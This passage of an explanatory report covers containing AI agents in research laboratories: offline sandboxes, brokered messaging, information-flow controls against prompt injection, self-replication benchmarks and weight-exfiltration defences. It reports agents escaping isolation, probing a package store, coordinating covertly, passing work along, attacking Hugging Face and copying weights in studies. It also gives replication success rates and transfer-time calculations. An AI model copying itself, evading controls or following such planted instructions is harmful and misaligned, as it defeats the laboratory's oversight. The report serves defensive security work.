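People with experience of such work had warned that complete disconnection would be difficult. A security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that training requires many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

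OpenAI's experience since then answers part of this objection. It resumed training with an offline copy of the web and now says that live access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Anthropic had started to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not acting alone. But OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without live access, so the effect on their abilities is unknown. Stored pages also cannot fully reproduce websites that change or respond in unexpected ways, so a laboratory may still need live tests to see how a model handles them.

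Removing package access can also give agents a reason to look for a way around the isolation if the offline collection is badly prepared. Suppose each run in the example laboratory needs ten packages, and any given package has a 99.5% chance of being in the collection. Only 95.1% of runs will then have every package they need, and about 49 of the 1,000 may be unable to complete their task. Missing resources of this kind led agents to start probing OpenAI's store in May.

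The laboratory can reduce this problem by running a known solution to each task inside the closed environment before any agent attempts it. For tasks without a known solution, it can at least check that every file and package named in the instructions is present. Both checks take time, and researchers have to repeat them whenever they change a task or update the collection.

These drawbacks are easier to justify for some tasks than others. Most programming tasks can probably use a fixed collection of packages, while browsing tasks need at least a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's August rules similarly limited high-risk runs to stored pages but let other research fetch live pages with the company's case-by-case approval.

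## Building a channel for systems that should exchange data

Some tasks need several agents, so a laboratory sometimes has to let data pass between runs that it would otherwise keep apart. If it connects two sandboxes directly, either agent can send the other anything it holds, including credentials and the answers to hidden tests. The laboratory has more control if it uses a broker, an ordinary program that receives every message and forwards only those that satisfy the laboratory's rules.

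The controls around the sandboxes are still necessary, because OpenAI believes that agents learned from using its approved collaboration tool to look for one another elsewhere.

### The broker's six steps

Suppose the example laboratory forms 30 teams of three from its 1,000 runs. In each team, an intake agent reads bug reports on a public website, a coding agent writes a fix using the laboratory's private source code, and a release agent tests the fix. The release agent can also install the fix in a live program and reply on the website. When the intake agent sends the coding agent a summary of a report, the broker takes six steps:

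1. Identify the sender. The intake agent presents a credential that works only from its own sandbox. The broker ignores any name in the message itself.
2. Check the route. An intake agent may send bug summaries to the coding agent in its team, which may send fixes to the release agent. The rules allow nothing in the opposite direction or between teams.
3. Check the format. A summary must name one of 64 programs, one of 16 versions and one of four levels of severity, followed by a description of up to 500 characters. The broker rejects anything else.
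4. Attach a label, which states who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. The harness keeps track of what the intake agent has read, so the agent cannot choose its own label.
5. Record the message, its label and the time in a store that no agent can read or change. If this fails, the broker holds the message back.
6. Deliver the message to the coding agent.

The laboratory issues the credentials, so it knows which run sent each message. The agents' self-made keys on the July message board could not show this. Each team has two routes, for a total of 60 out of the 999,000 possible one-way routes among 1,000 runs.

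The format limits how much a message can carry. The program, version and severity fields hold 6, 4 and 2 bits, so an agent that could fill in only those fields would need 22 messages to pass on a 256-bit key. The coding agent also needs the description to do its job, and at 8 bits per character that field can hold 4,000 bits, enough for 15 such keys.

The broker is also a shared service, so it has the same dangers as a package store. It should not reveal to one team how busy another is, and an agent that took control of it could read and forge every message. A laboratory therefore has good reason to keep the broker small and to write its checks as ordinary code, since a language model doing the checks might follow instructions hidden in the messages.

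### What the agent protocols specify

Two open protocols cover part of this work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and its current specification dates from 28 July 2026. The Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another. It reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

In March, the Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted an authorisation framework that builds on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program use a token for limited access instead of a user's password. In its June revision, the Model Context Protocol (2025) began to require clients to name the server they want a token for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to obtain a token meant for another.

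Identity is less settled, because the July 2026 revision removed sessions and clients are not required to identify themselves on each request. The change list of the Model Context Protocol (2026) only recommends it. Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something between requests gives the client a handle, a reference that the client sends back as an ordinary argument. Agents could pass these handles to one another much as they pass credentials, so a laboratory should make each handle work only for the run that received it.

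Under Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and the kinds of login it accepts. Version 1.0 allows cards to be signed, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) notes that a card grants no permissions. Operators still have to check credentials, decide which cards to trust and restrict which agents others can reach. SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* adds that the protocol does not prescribe how to verify a card and leaves implementers to manage credentials. Both accounts come from companies that sell products to fill these gaps.

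In November, the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a way for a client to obtain further permissions step by step. AGNTCY, which develops identity software for agents, therefore slightly overstates the gap for MCP when it argues that neither protocol specifies what happens when an agent needs authority it lacks. But the operator still has to decide who may grant those permissions, because a laboratory with thousands of unattended runs has no user to ask.

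MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* describes standard fields that let monitoring software follow a request from one system to the next. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* deprecates MCP's own logging feature. The new fields show the path of a request, but the laboratory has to decide whether to keep the request's contents, for how long, and who may read them.

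### How labels combine

The release agent has permission to read the fix and to post on the public website. If the laboratory checked only these permissions, the agent could publish private source code without breaking a rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that either allows or denies access to a resource. Information-flow control instead labels data and tracks the labels through the system.

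The labels cover secrecy and trust. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing long-lived agents, traces these to two classic security models. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, secret data must not reach anyone without the right to read it. Under Biba, untrustworthy data must not influence actions that require trustworthy input.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how the labels combine. If an agent makes something new from x and y, then

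readers(new) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted. In other words, only people who may read both ingredients may read the mixture, and one untrusted ingredient makes the whole mixture untrusted.

The bug report's path through the three agents shows the effect.

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report on the public website | Anyone | No |
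| Intake agent's summary | Anyone | No |
| Private source code | Coding agent, release agent, engineers | Yes |
| Coding agent's fix | Coding agent, release agent, engineers | No |

The fix is secret because it derives from the source code, and untrusted because it also derives from the bug report. The broker may deliver it to the release agent, which is a permitted reader. The release agent may run the fix in a closed test environment, because nothing leaves that environment and nothing outside it changes. It may not post the fix on the website, because the public is not a permitted reader. It also may not install the fix in a live program, because that is a consequential action and the fix is untrusted.

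The labels block both actions even if the bug report was honest. To use the fix, the laboratory needs a way to change a label, such as a review by an engineer. The engineer should decide separately about secrecy and trust, since a fix may be safe to install but not to publish. If each of the 30 teams produced ten fixes a day and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 25 hours of work a day. If engineers reviewed only the most important tenth of the fixes, the reviews would take two and a half hours a day.

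Reading the fix also changes the release agent's label. Everything it writes afterwards counts as secret and untrusted, even a harmless reply such as "we are working on it". Costa and colleagues adopt this cautious rule because nobody can trace precisely which parts of its context a model used to write a given sentence.

Costa and colleagues' guarantee is still weaker than noninterference, which they considered too restrictive because it would in effect forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret. Their guarantee covers data that an agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices or from timing. If an outsider can see which of four tools an agent calls, each call can reveal up to two bits about the private data behind the choice.

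### FIDES and CaMeL

Most of this research aims to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which applies the labels without tainting everything the agent does. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's own, FIDES stores the data as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then tell a tool to send the data to someone without seeing the data itself.

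Sometimes the model needs information from a variable. FIDES can then send a question to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, and restrict the form of the answer. In the example, the release agent's question could be whether the fix had passed its tests. A yes or no carries one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction, so the laboratory may decide to let the answer influence a consequential action.

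Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its label checks switched off, and none succeeded with the checks on, once the researchers had corrected the benchmark's scoring. The researchers had marked as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that the benchmark's attacks use. This gave the checks an advantage they would not have in a laboratory, where nobody knows in advance where an attack will come from.

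The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Label checks alone halved the ordinary agent's average. FIDES recovered about 8 points of the loss but remained 34 points below an agent without protection. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3%, but for the stronger model o1 with the checks switched off. Some of the failures are deliberate, because several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what an attack would have it do.

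CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also uses two models but makes the plan in advance. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter runs this program, and a quarantined model extracts what it needs from untrusted content. Every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which a policy uses to allow or deny each tool call. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add new branches.

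A fixed plan works poorly when the agent cannot foresee what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's design to agents that operate a desktop, where a plan averages 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks develop over several turns. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal analysis, also identifies gaps in CaMeL's defences.

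FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the planning model is trusted and only the data may be hostile. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states this assumption for systems of this kind. It matters inside a laboratory because an agent may break rules on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Secrecy labels would still restrict such an agent, because ordinary code enforces them. Trust labels would help much less, since an agent can make a harmful plan from trustworthy data.

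### Why a message from another agent is only data

The broker's identity check establishes which agent sent a message, but not where its content came from. The intake agent may have a valid credential and be working as intended, yet still pass on a sentence that an outsider planted in a bug report. If the coding agent follows that sentence as an instruction, the outsider is directing an agent with access to the source code. The coding agent should therefore treat the intake agent's summary only as information about the bug and take its instructions from another source.

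Protecting each agent separately does not secure the exchange between them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL in every agent of a small team and found that text one agent had safely handled as data could reach the next agent as part of its instructions. They also prove that a single tool that returns untrusted data is enough to create this weakness in any hierarchy of two or more agents that can carry out ordinary combinations of requests.

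The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every message into an instruction and data. The instruction must not depend on the output of any tool. The receiving agent's planning model can refer to the data by name but cannot read it. The interpreter enforces this division, so neither agent has to be relied on to respect it. In the example, the instruction might be "write a fix for the bug in the attached summary", in words that come from an engineer's original request, and the data would be the summary.

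Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without protection came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the benchmark cannot measure what the protocol adds for a model that strong. For any one model, no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

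On a second benchmark, of 112 industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data across agents lowered it by only another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. A laboratory that already accepts the drop from CaMeL therefore has little reason to leave out the separation across agents.

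Planted instructions are more dangerous if they tell the agent reading them to pass them on. In 2024, researchers showed that AI email assistants could spread a planted instruction by including it in the messages they wrote. How far such an instruction spreads depends on how many agents each recipient contacts and how often they obey. If every agent that obeys sends the instruction to four others, and 30% of those obey, each agent leads 1.2 more to obey on average, and the instruction can spread through the whole laboratory. If only 20% obey, the average falls to 0.8, and the chain dies out after an average of five agents have obeyed, counting the first.

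Better-trained models lower the share of agents that obey an instruction, but the broker's list of routes limits its spread more firmly. An instruction that enters through an intake agent can reach at most two other agents through the broker, even if every agent obeys. The laboratory can also restrict what one agent may authorise another to do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such limits on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They lowered task completion by 13.9 points in a strict version and by 8.6 points in an interactive one.

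### Labels that only accumulate

Labels that cannot be relaxed become stricter as data spread, until they block most useful actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" in teams of agents that divide the steps of a task among themselves. The simulation contained no language models and measured how many steps introduced sensitive data or came after the agent had been exposed to some.

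How the agents were connected made a clear difference. With five working agents and four sensitive steps out of 20, the share of affected steps was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinating agent than when the agents were connected directly. The coordinator stores what it relays, so it picks up every label and passes it on. A broker that keeps nothing between messages should avoid this problem and still give the laboratory a single place to check and record messages, though Gregory and colleagues did not test one.

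Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread, as did using more agents. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every pair is directly connected, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Even the best arrangement did not prevent label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a controlled way to relax labels.

Several systems from 2026 try to lower the cost in completed tasks:

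- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo. An agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a policy that looks at where data came from. With only the benchmark's built-in defence, it completed 83.7%.
- *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) blocked every attack but one, which it attributes to the benchmark's scoring. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without needing a separate planner.
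- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subordinate agent use tools freely at first and restricts them once the agent has read untrusted data.
- The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* did about as well on AgentDojo as an agent without protection, but the test assumed that the user approves every disclosure.

That last assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for a training job with thousands of runs. The choice of policy seems to matter as much as the mechanism that enforces it, since changing only the policy in the first comparison nearly doubled the number of completed tasks. A laboratory could reserve the strictest rules for agents that can install software or contact outsiders, and use looser ones where a mistake stays inside the sandbox.

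### Private data in internal messages

Agents also tell one another more than they need to. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of two agents on 1,000 invented office tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task came with 29 private facts, but only three were necessary. An agent that schedules an appointment, for instance, needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis.

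In 4,979 runs with five models, 27.2% of the final answers contained a private fact that should have been left out, compared with 68.8% of the internal exchanges. In 41.7% of runs, an internal channel leaked a private fact but the final answer did not. Since 68.9% of runs had a leak somewhere, a check of final answers would miss about three in five of the runs that leaked. The paper's abstract understates the problem by giving 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss.

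Attacks made little difference to the internal rate, which was 69.3% in tasks without an attack and 66.3% in tasks with the strongest attacks. Agents seem to routinely pass on their whole context.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to a laboratory today. It used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rates for internal messages ranged from 28.1% to 96.2% across models. It also counted any unnecessary fact as a leak, even if the message never left the system. That standard is strict for two agents on the same job, but sensible when the recipient has internet access and the sender does not.

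Filters that examined only final answers had no effect on internal messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues then placed a filter between the agents in 120 of the tasks. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. This filter was given a list of the private facts in each task, which a real broker would rarely have. Searching for patterns, such as the format of an identity number, found only 18% of leaks because the models mostly paraphrased. A broker can avoid much of this difficulty by replacing free text with fixed fields wherever the task allows.

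The broker's record needs protection for the same reason. El Yagoubi and colleagues found private data in the requests that agents sent to tools at rates between 62% and 86%, depending on the model. The rate was even higher in system logs, though that sample was smaller. A record of every message from all 30 teams would bring together private data that no single agent was allowed to see.

### What a content check cannot find

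Some data can carry an influence that neither a filter nor a human reader would notice. In experiments on what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025, one model, the teacher, is told to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then produces unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers, that never mentions cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a second model trained on those numbers sometimes begins to bring up cats itself. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when both models had started from the same original model.

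Researchers have reproduced the effect with several models but disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Some of the most reliable results came from OpenAI's models, but outsiders cannot easily test this explanation on them because the company does not disclose how its public training service works.

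These experiments concern training and do not show that an agent can pick up a trait just by reading a message. The risk arises if the laboratory later trains a model on transcripts or on data that its agents have exchanged. In the example laboratory, all 1,000 runs use the same weights, so any model trained further from those weights would share its origin with the agents.

No rule about the content of messages would help here, because every number in the sequence is harmless. The broker's label could instead record which model and version produced each piece of data. If the laboratory later found a fault in one version, it could exclude everything that version had written without having to recognise the fault in the text.

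## Keeping model weights and running copies in place

A broker can control the messages agents exchange, but it does not stop an agent from trying to move the model. Reports that an AI system "copied itself" can mean that it copied its weights to another machine, started more instances through a service the laboratory already runs, or handed its unfinished work to another agent. Only a copy of the weights can put the model beyond the laboratory's reach.

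### Weights, instances and working state

Deleting the original weights does not stop a copy that is already on an outside machine. An agent that starts more instances does not move the weights. It sends a request to the inference service, the system of GPU servers that runs the model and returns its output. OpenAI's collaboration tool starts subagents in a similar way. The laboratory can stop these instances at any time, but until it notices them, they use its processors and may do work nobody assigned.

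Much of a run's working state is text, so the recipient does not need special hardware and can even be a different model.

| Event | What moves | Size in the example laboratory | How the laboratory can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The file of learned numbers | 1 terabyte | Only by getting control of the other machine |
| Starting more instances | A request to the inference service | A few kilobytes | Stop the instances and cancel the credential they used |
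| Handing over working state | Notes, files or a saved disk | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Delete every copy and stop the runs that have read it |

### The handover of 9 July

PHASEONE10841 gave a clear example of an agent passing on its working state when it handed over its research on the July message board. Its successor asked for its full notes, and METR quotes PHASEONE10841's reasoning that the successor "can take over research".

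After reading the notes, the successor decided not to inspect one piece of source code because its predecessor had already done so. But it also inherited the group's mistaken belief about the scorer, which shaped much of the work it assigned to others.

The weights stayed in place, and the older agent kept running. Its successor planned to thank it and coordinate with it. Ending the older run after the handover would have achieved little, because its research was already in another agent's context and on the board.

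The board also preserved work when some of the agents' containers were reset during the evaluation. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so an agent could lose several hours of work and then read about it in its own earlier messages.

### What a lasting copy needs

Copying a model's weights is much harder than passing on notes. A copy needs five things to keep running, and a laboratory can prevent this by blocking any one of them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute covers the same requirements in four domains, taken from RepliBench, a benchmark the Institute created in 2025.

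| What the copy needs | What that involves | RepliBench domain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Reading the file, and decrypting it if necessary | Obtaining weights |
| Transfer | Moving the file to another machine | Obtaining weights |
| Computing power | Finding or paying for suitable processors | Obtaining compute |
| A working installation | Getting the model and its harness to run there | Replicating onto compute |
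| Continued access | Keeping the copy running after restarts and attempts to remove it | Persisting on compute |

RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. It scores these tasks separately and never asks a model to complete the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups under a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in a share s of independent attempts, that chance is

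1 − (1 − s)¹⁰.

This exceeds 50% when s is above 6.7%. The score therefore shows that a model can sometimes complete a task, but not that it does so reliably. If a laboratory would stop an agent after its first failed attempt, the single-attempt success rate is more relevant.

The Institute published later results in December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). They cover 11 of the 20 evaluations and give success rates instead of pass@10 scores. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

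Success on the parts does not translate directly into success on the whole. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance at each of the five steps. If it gets one attempt at each and the steps are independent, it completes all five

0.6⁵ = 7.8%

of the time. If it can try each step three times, its chance at each one rises to 93.6% and its chance of completing all five to 72%. The opportunity to fail and try again makes more difference here than a moderate improvement in the model's ability, since even an 80% chance at each step would give only 33% with single attempts.

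In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The Institute considered real-world success unlikely at the time, because its tasks were simplified and a model making a real attempt would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing.

### Tests of the whole sequence in 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a test that combined most of these steps. They told each model to break into a prepared server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

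| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Rate | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Another model's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Another model's | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another model's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Another model's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
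| GPT-5.4 | Another model's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The researchers gave the Claude and GPT models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to copy instead of their own, which stayed on their developers' servers, where the agents could only send requests to them. The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can install a model once it has the file, but does not measure whether it could obtain its own weights.

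The three Claude models almost always gained full control of the server, so their improvement came mainly from the later steps. Opus 4 transferred the weights in 8 of 36 runs, Opus 4.5 in 32 of 37 and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36. Opus 4.5 rarely got the copy to work, but Opus 4.6 usually did. A laboratory can therefore no longer count on an agent failing at installation, which was one of the weaknesses the Institute found in 2025.

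Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, matched GPT-5.4. The comparison is loose because the Qwen model had a smaller file to copy and could pass the second half of the job to a fresh agent. GPT-5.4 had only 36 runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 50%.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three further machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy starting the next attack and nobody intervening after the first instruction. This single chain, on machines the researchers had set up, shows that a copy can repeat the process but doesn't measure how often it would. In another version of the test, in which the agent also had to start the next attack, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need to attack 16 suitable machines on average to produce one more copy.

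Suitable machines are also scarce. Each server in the test had one simple flaw, no defences and enough graphics processors to run the model, and the agent knew its address. The researchers expect finding such machines on the internet to be the main obstacle in practice. They did not test how long a copy would survive once a defender was looking for it, so continued access remains largely unmeasured.

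### Whether models try

The Institute's report defines self-replication as a model creating new copies of itself without being explicitly asked to, but its benchmark tests what models can do when told to. As of December 2025, the Institute had not seen any model attempt self-replication unprompted.

Researchers have observed models trying to copy themselves under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study that trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an apparent opportunity to copy its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. In both studies, the models had an unusually direct reason to copy themselves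 and an easy opportunity to do so, so the rates do not predict how often an agent would try during ordinary work.

A model's refusals are not a dependable safeguard either. GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 56% of the Palisade runs, and Opus 4.6 in 10%. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs against the first kind of server, none against the second and 78% against the third, although the researchers asked for essentially the same thing each time.

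An agent may also have no use for a copy of its weights. In July, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their tests. More running instances or another agent's notes could help with that, but a copy of the model on an outside server would have helped much less. Of the three events, a laboratory should therefore expect handovers far more often than theft of the weights, although theft would do more lasting harm.

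### Keeping the weights away from agents

The simplest safeguard is to give agents access to the model only through the inference service. The sandbox then contains no weights to copy, which is why the Claude and GPT agents in the Palisade test could not copy their own weights. The service has to accept only a narrow set of requests, because an agent that took control of one of its servers would be on a machine that holds the weights.

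Encryption protects the stored weights as long as a thief does not also get the key. The laboratory should keep the keys in a separate system that releases them only to servers running approved software. But a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the server may be able to read them from its memory. Some processors make this harder by keeping that memory encrypted, even from the machine's administrator.

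If a key may have leaked, the laboratory can rekey the weights, which means encrypting them again with a new key. This protects the copies the laboratory still has, but someone who has already taken a copy and the old key can still decrypt that copy.

People sometimes have a legitimate reason to move the weights, for instance to a new data centre. Requiring two people to approve each release means that one stolen account is not enough. Suppose 50 employees can approve releases, and each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If any one of them can release the weights alone, the chance that a thief gets the necessary access is

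1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%.

If two approvals are required, the chance that at least two accounts are compromised is 9%. Cutting the number of approvers to ten lowers it further, to 0.4%. These figures assume that accounts are compromised independently. An agent with administrator access to the approval system might not need any employee's account, so that system must be unreachable from the network where agents run.

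### How long an egress limit delays a theft

The laboratory can also slow any copying of the weights by limiting how fast data leave the weights servers. This need not disrupt normal work, because ordinary model output is text, which is far smaller than the weights. If the example laboratory's 1,000 agents each receive 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four characters per token, the combined output is only 1.6 megabits a second.

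The time it takes to move the weights, in seconds, is

8 × S / (c × n × R),

where S is the size of the file in bytes, c is the factor by which a thief can shrink it, n is the number of routes and R is the speed of each route in bits a second. For one terabyte, the formula gives:

| Limit on each route | One route | File shrunk to a quarter | Ten routes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
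| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |

Compression can realistically shrink some models' weight files to a quarter of their size. Developers routinely store weights with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, and the model usually still works, though somewhat less well. A laboratory that already stores its weights this way has less to fear from further compression, but its file is already smaller.

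Parallel routes are easier for the laboratory to control, provided it limits their combined speed. If it allows each of the 50 hosts one megabit a second, together they can send 50 megabits a second, and the transfer takes less than two days instead of 93. The laboratory should also limit the total amount of data sent over days or weeks, because a slow transfer may never exceed a limit on speed.

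A limit only slows a transfer, so the laboratory has to notice it before it finishes. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, slightly longer than a terabyte takes to transfer at 10 megabits a second. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. An interrupted transfer usually gives the thief little, because most models will not run properly with a large part of their weights missing.

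Limited bandwidth protects smaller models less. The Qwen weights in the Palisade test were about 119 gigabytes, which would take just over a day to transfer at 10 megabits per second. In some runs the agent avoided the transfer by downloading the same weights from a public website, which is possible only when a model's developer has published them.

An egress limit also does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains a second model to imitate the first from its answers. A billion tokens of output take up about four gigabytes, which would take 53 minutes to send at 10 megabits a second. One instance producing 50 tokens a second would need 231 days to write that much, but 1,000 instances would need less than six hours. A limit on the number of instances therefore protects against distillation better than a limit on outgoing data. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original,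 but the laboratory would have no more control over it than over a stolen copy.

### Limiting instances and clearing working state

A quota has to cover every agent that a run starts, whether directly or through subagents. Suppose each agent in the example laboratory may start four subagents, and each of those may start four more. After five rounds, a single run could grow to 1,365 agents without any of them exceeding its limit. If the laboratory counts every agent against the original run and allows five in total, its 1,000 runs can never exceed 5,000 agents.

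The inference service should also accept a run's credential only from that run's sandbox. Otherwise, an agent that collected credentials from 100 other runs could use their allowances too, starting up to 400 more instances if those runs had started none.

Quotas and egress limits do little to keep working state in place because it is small. Notes of 100,000 words take up about 600 kilobytes and would pass through even a one-megabit-per-second connection in five seconds. The laboratory therefore has to delete the state when a run ends, including the run's files, saved disks, stored context and anything it left in a shared service.

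If a job has to resume from saved state, the laboratory can encrypt that state and allow only the same run to restore it. It should also issue new credentials when the job resumes, because the old disk may contain credentials that other runs could use.

### RAND's security levels and the laboratories' commitments

The protection model weights need depends on who might try to take them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each intended to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

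| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
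| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's scale measures human effort, and AI agents do not fit it neatly. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, close to the headcount of a level 5 operation, but the attack lasted only a few days. Agents also start inside the laboratory with valid credentials, so they resemble insiders more than outside hackers. A laboratory that applies RAND's levels to its own models has to consider the access an agent already has as well as its skill.

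The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security in line with RAND's level 2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic defines its own standards. When it activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. ASL-3 did not aim to stop insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, or states that target Anthropic specifically. An agent with administrator access to such a system would have much in common with those insiders.

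Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication a smaller role in their safety frameworks while models' measured ability to replicate has risen sharply. According to Air and colleagues, the ability to replicate autonomously originally triggered ASL-3 safeguards at Anthropic. The company made it a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked abilities to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released. Other dangerous abilities can still trigger the same safeguards, so these changes do not necessarily weaken the protection of weights. But a laboratory could now have a model that is good at copying itself without having to strengthen security for that reason alone.

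Both companies recognise that a model could steal its own weights, though not always in the rules that set their security levels. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk lists this among the ways a model could cause serious harm. OpenAI's plan after the July incident assumes that any single run, service or machine in its research network may be compromised, and warns that models may attack the systems meant to control them. The plan comes closer than RAND's scale to treating agents as attackers, but it covers the whole research network and does not set a level of protection for weights.

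### Whether agents copied weights in 2026

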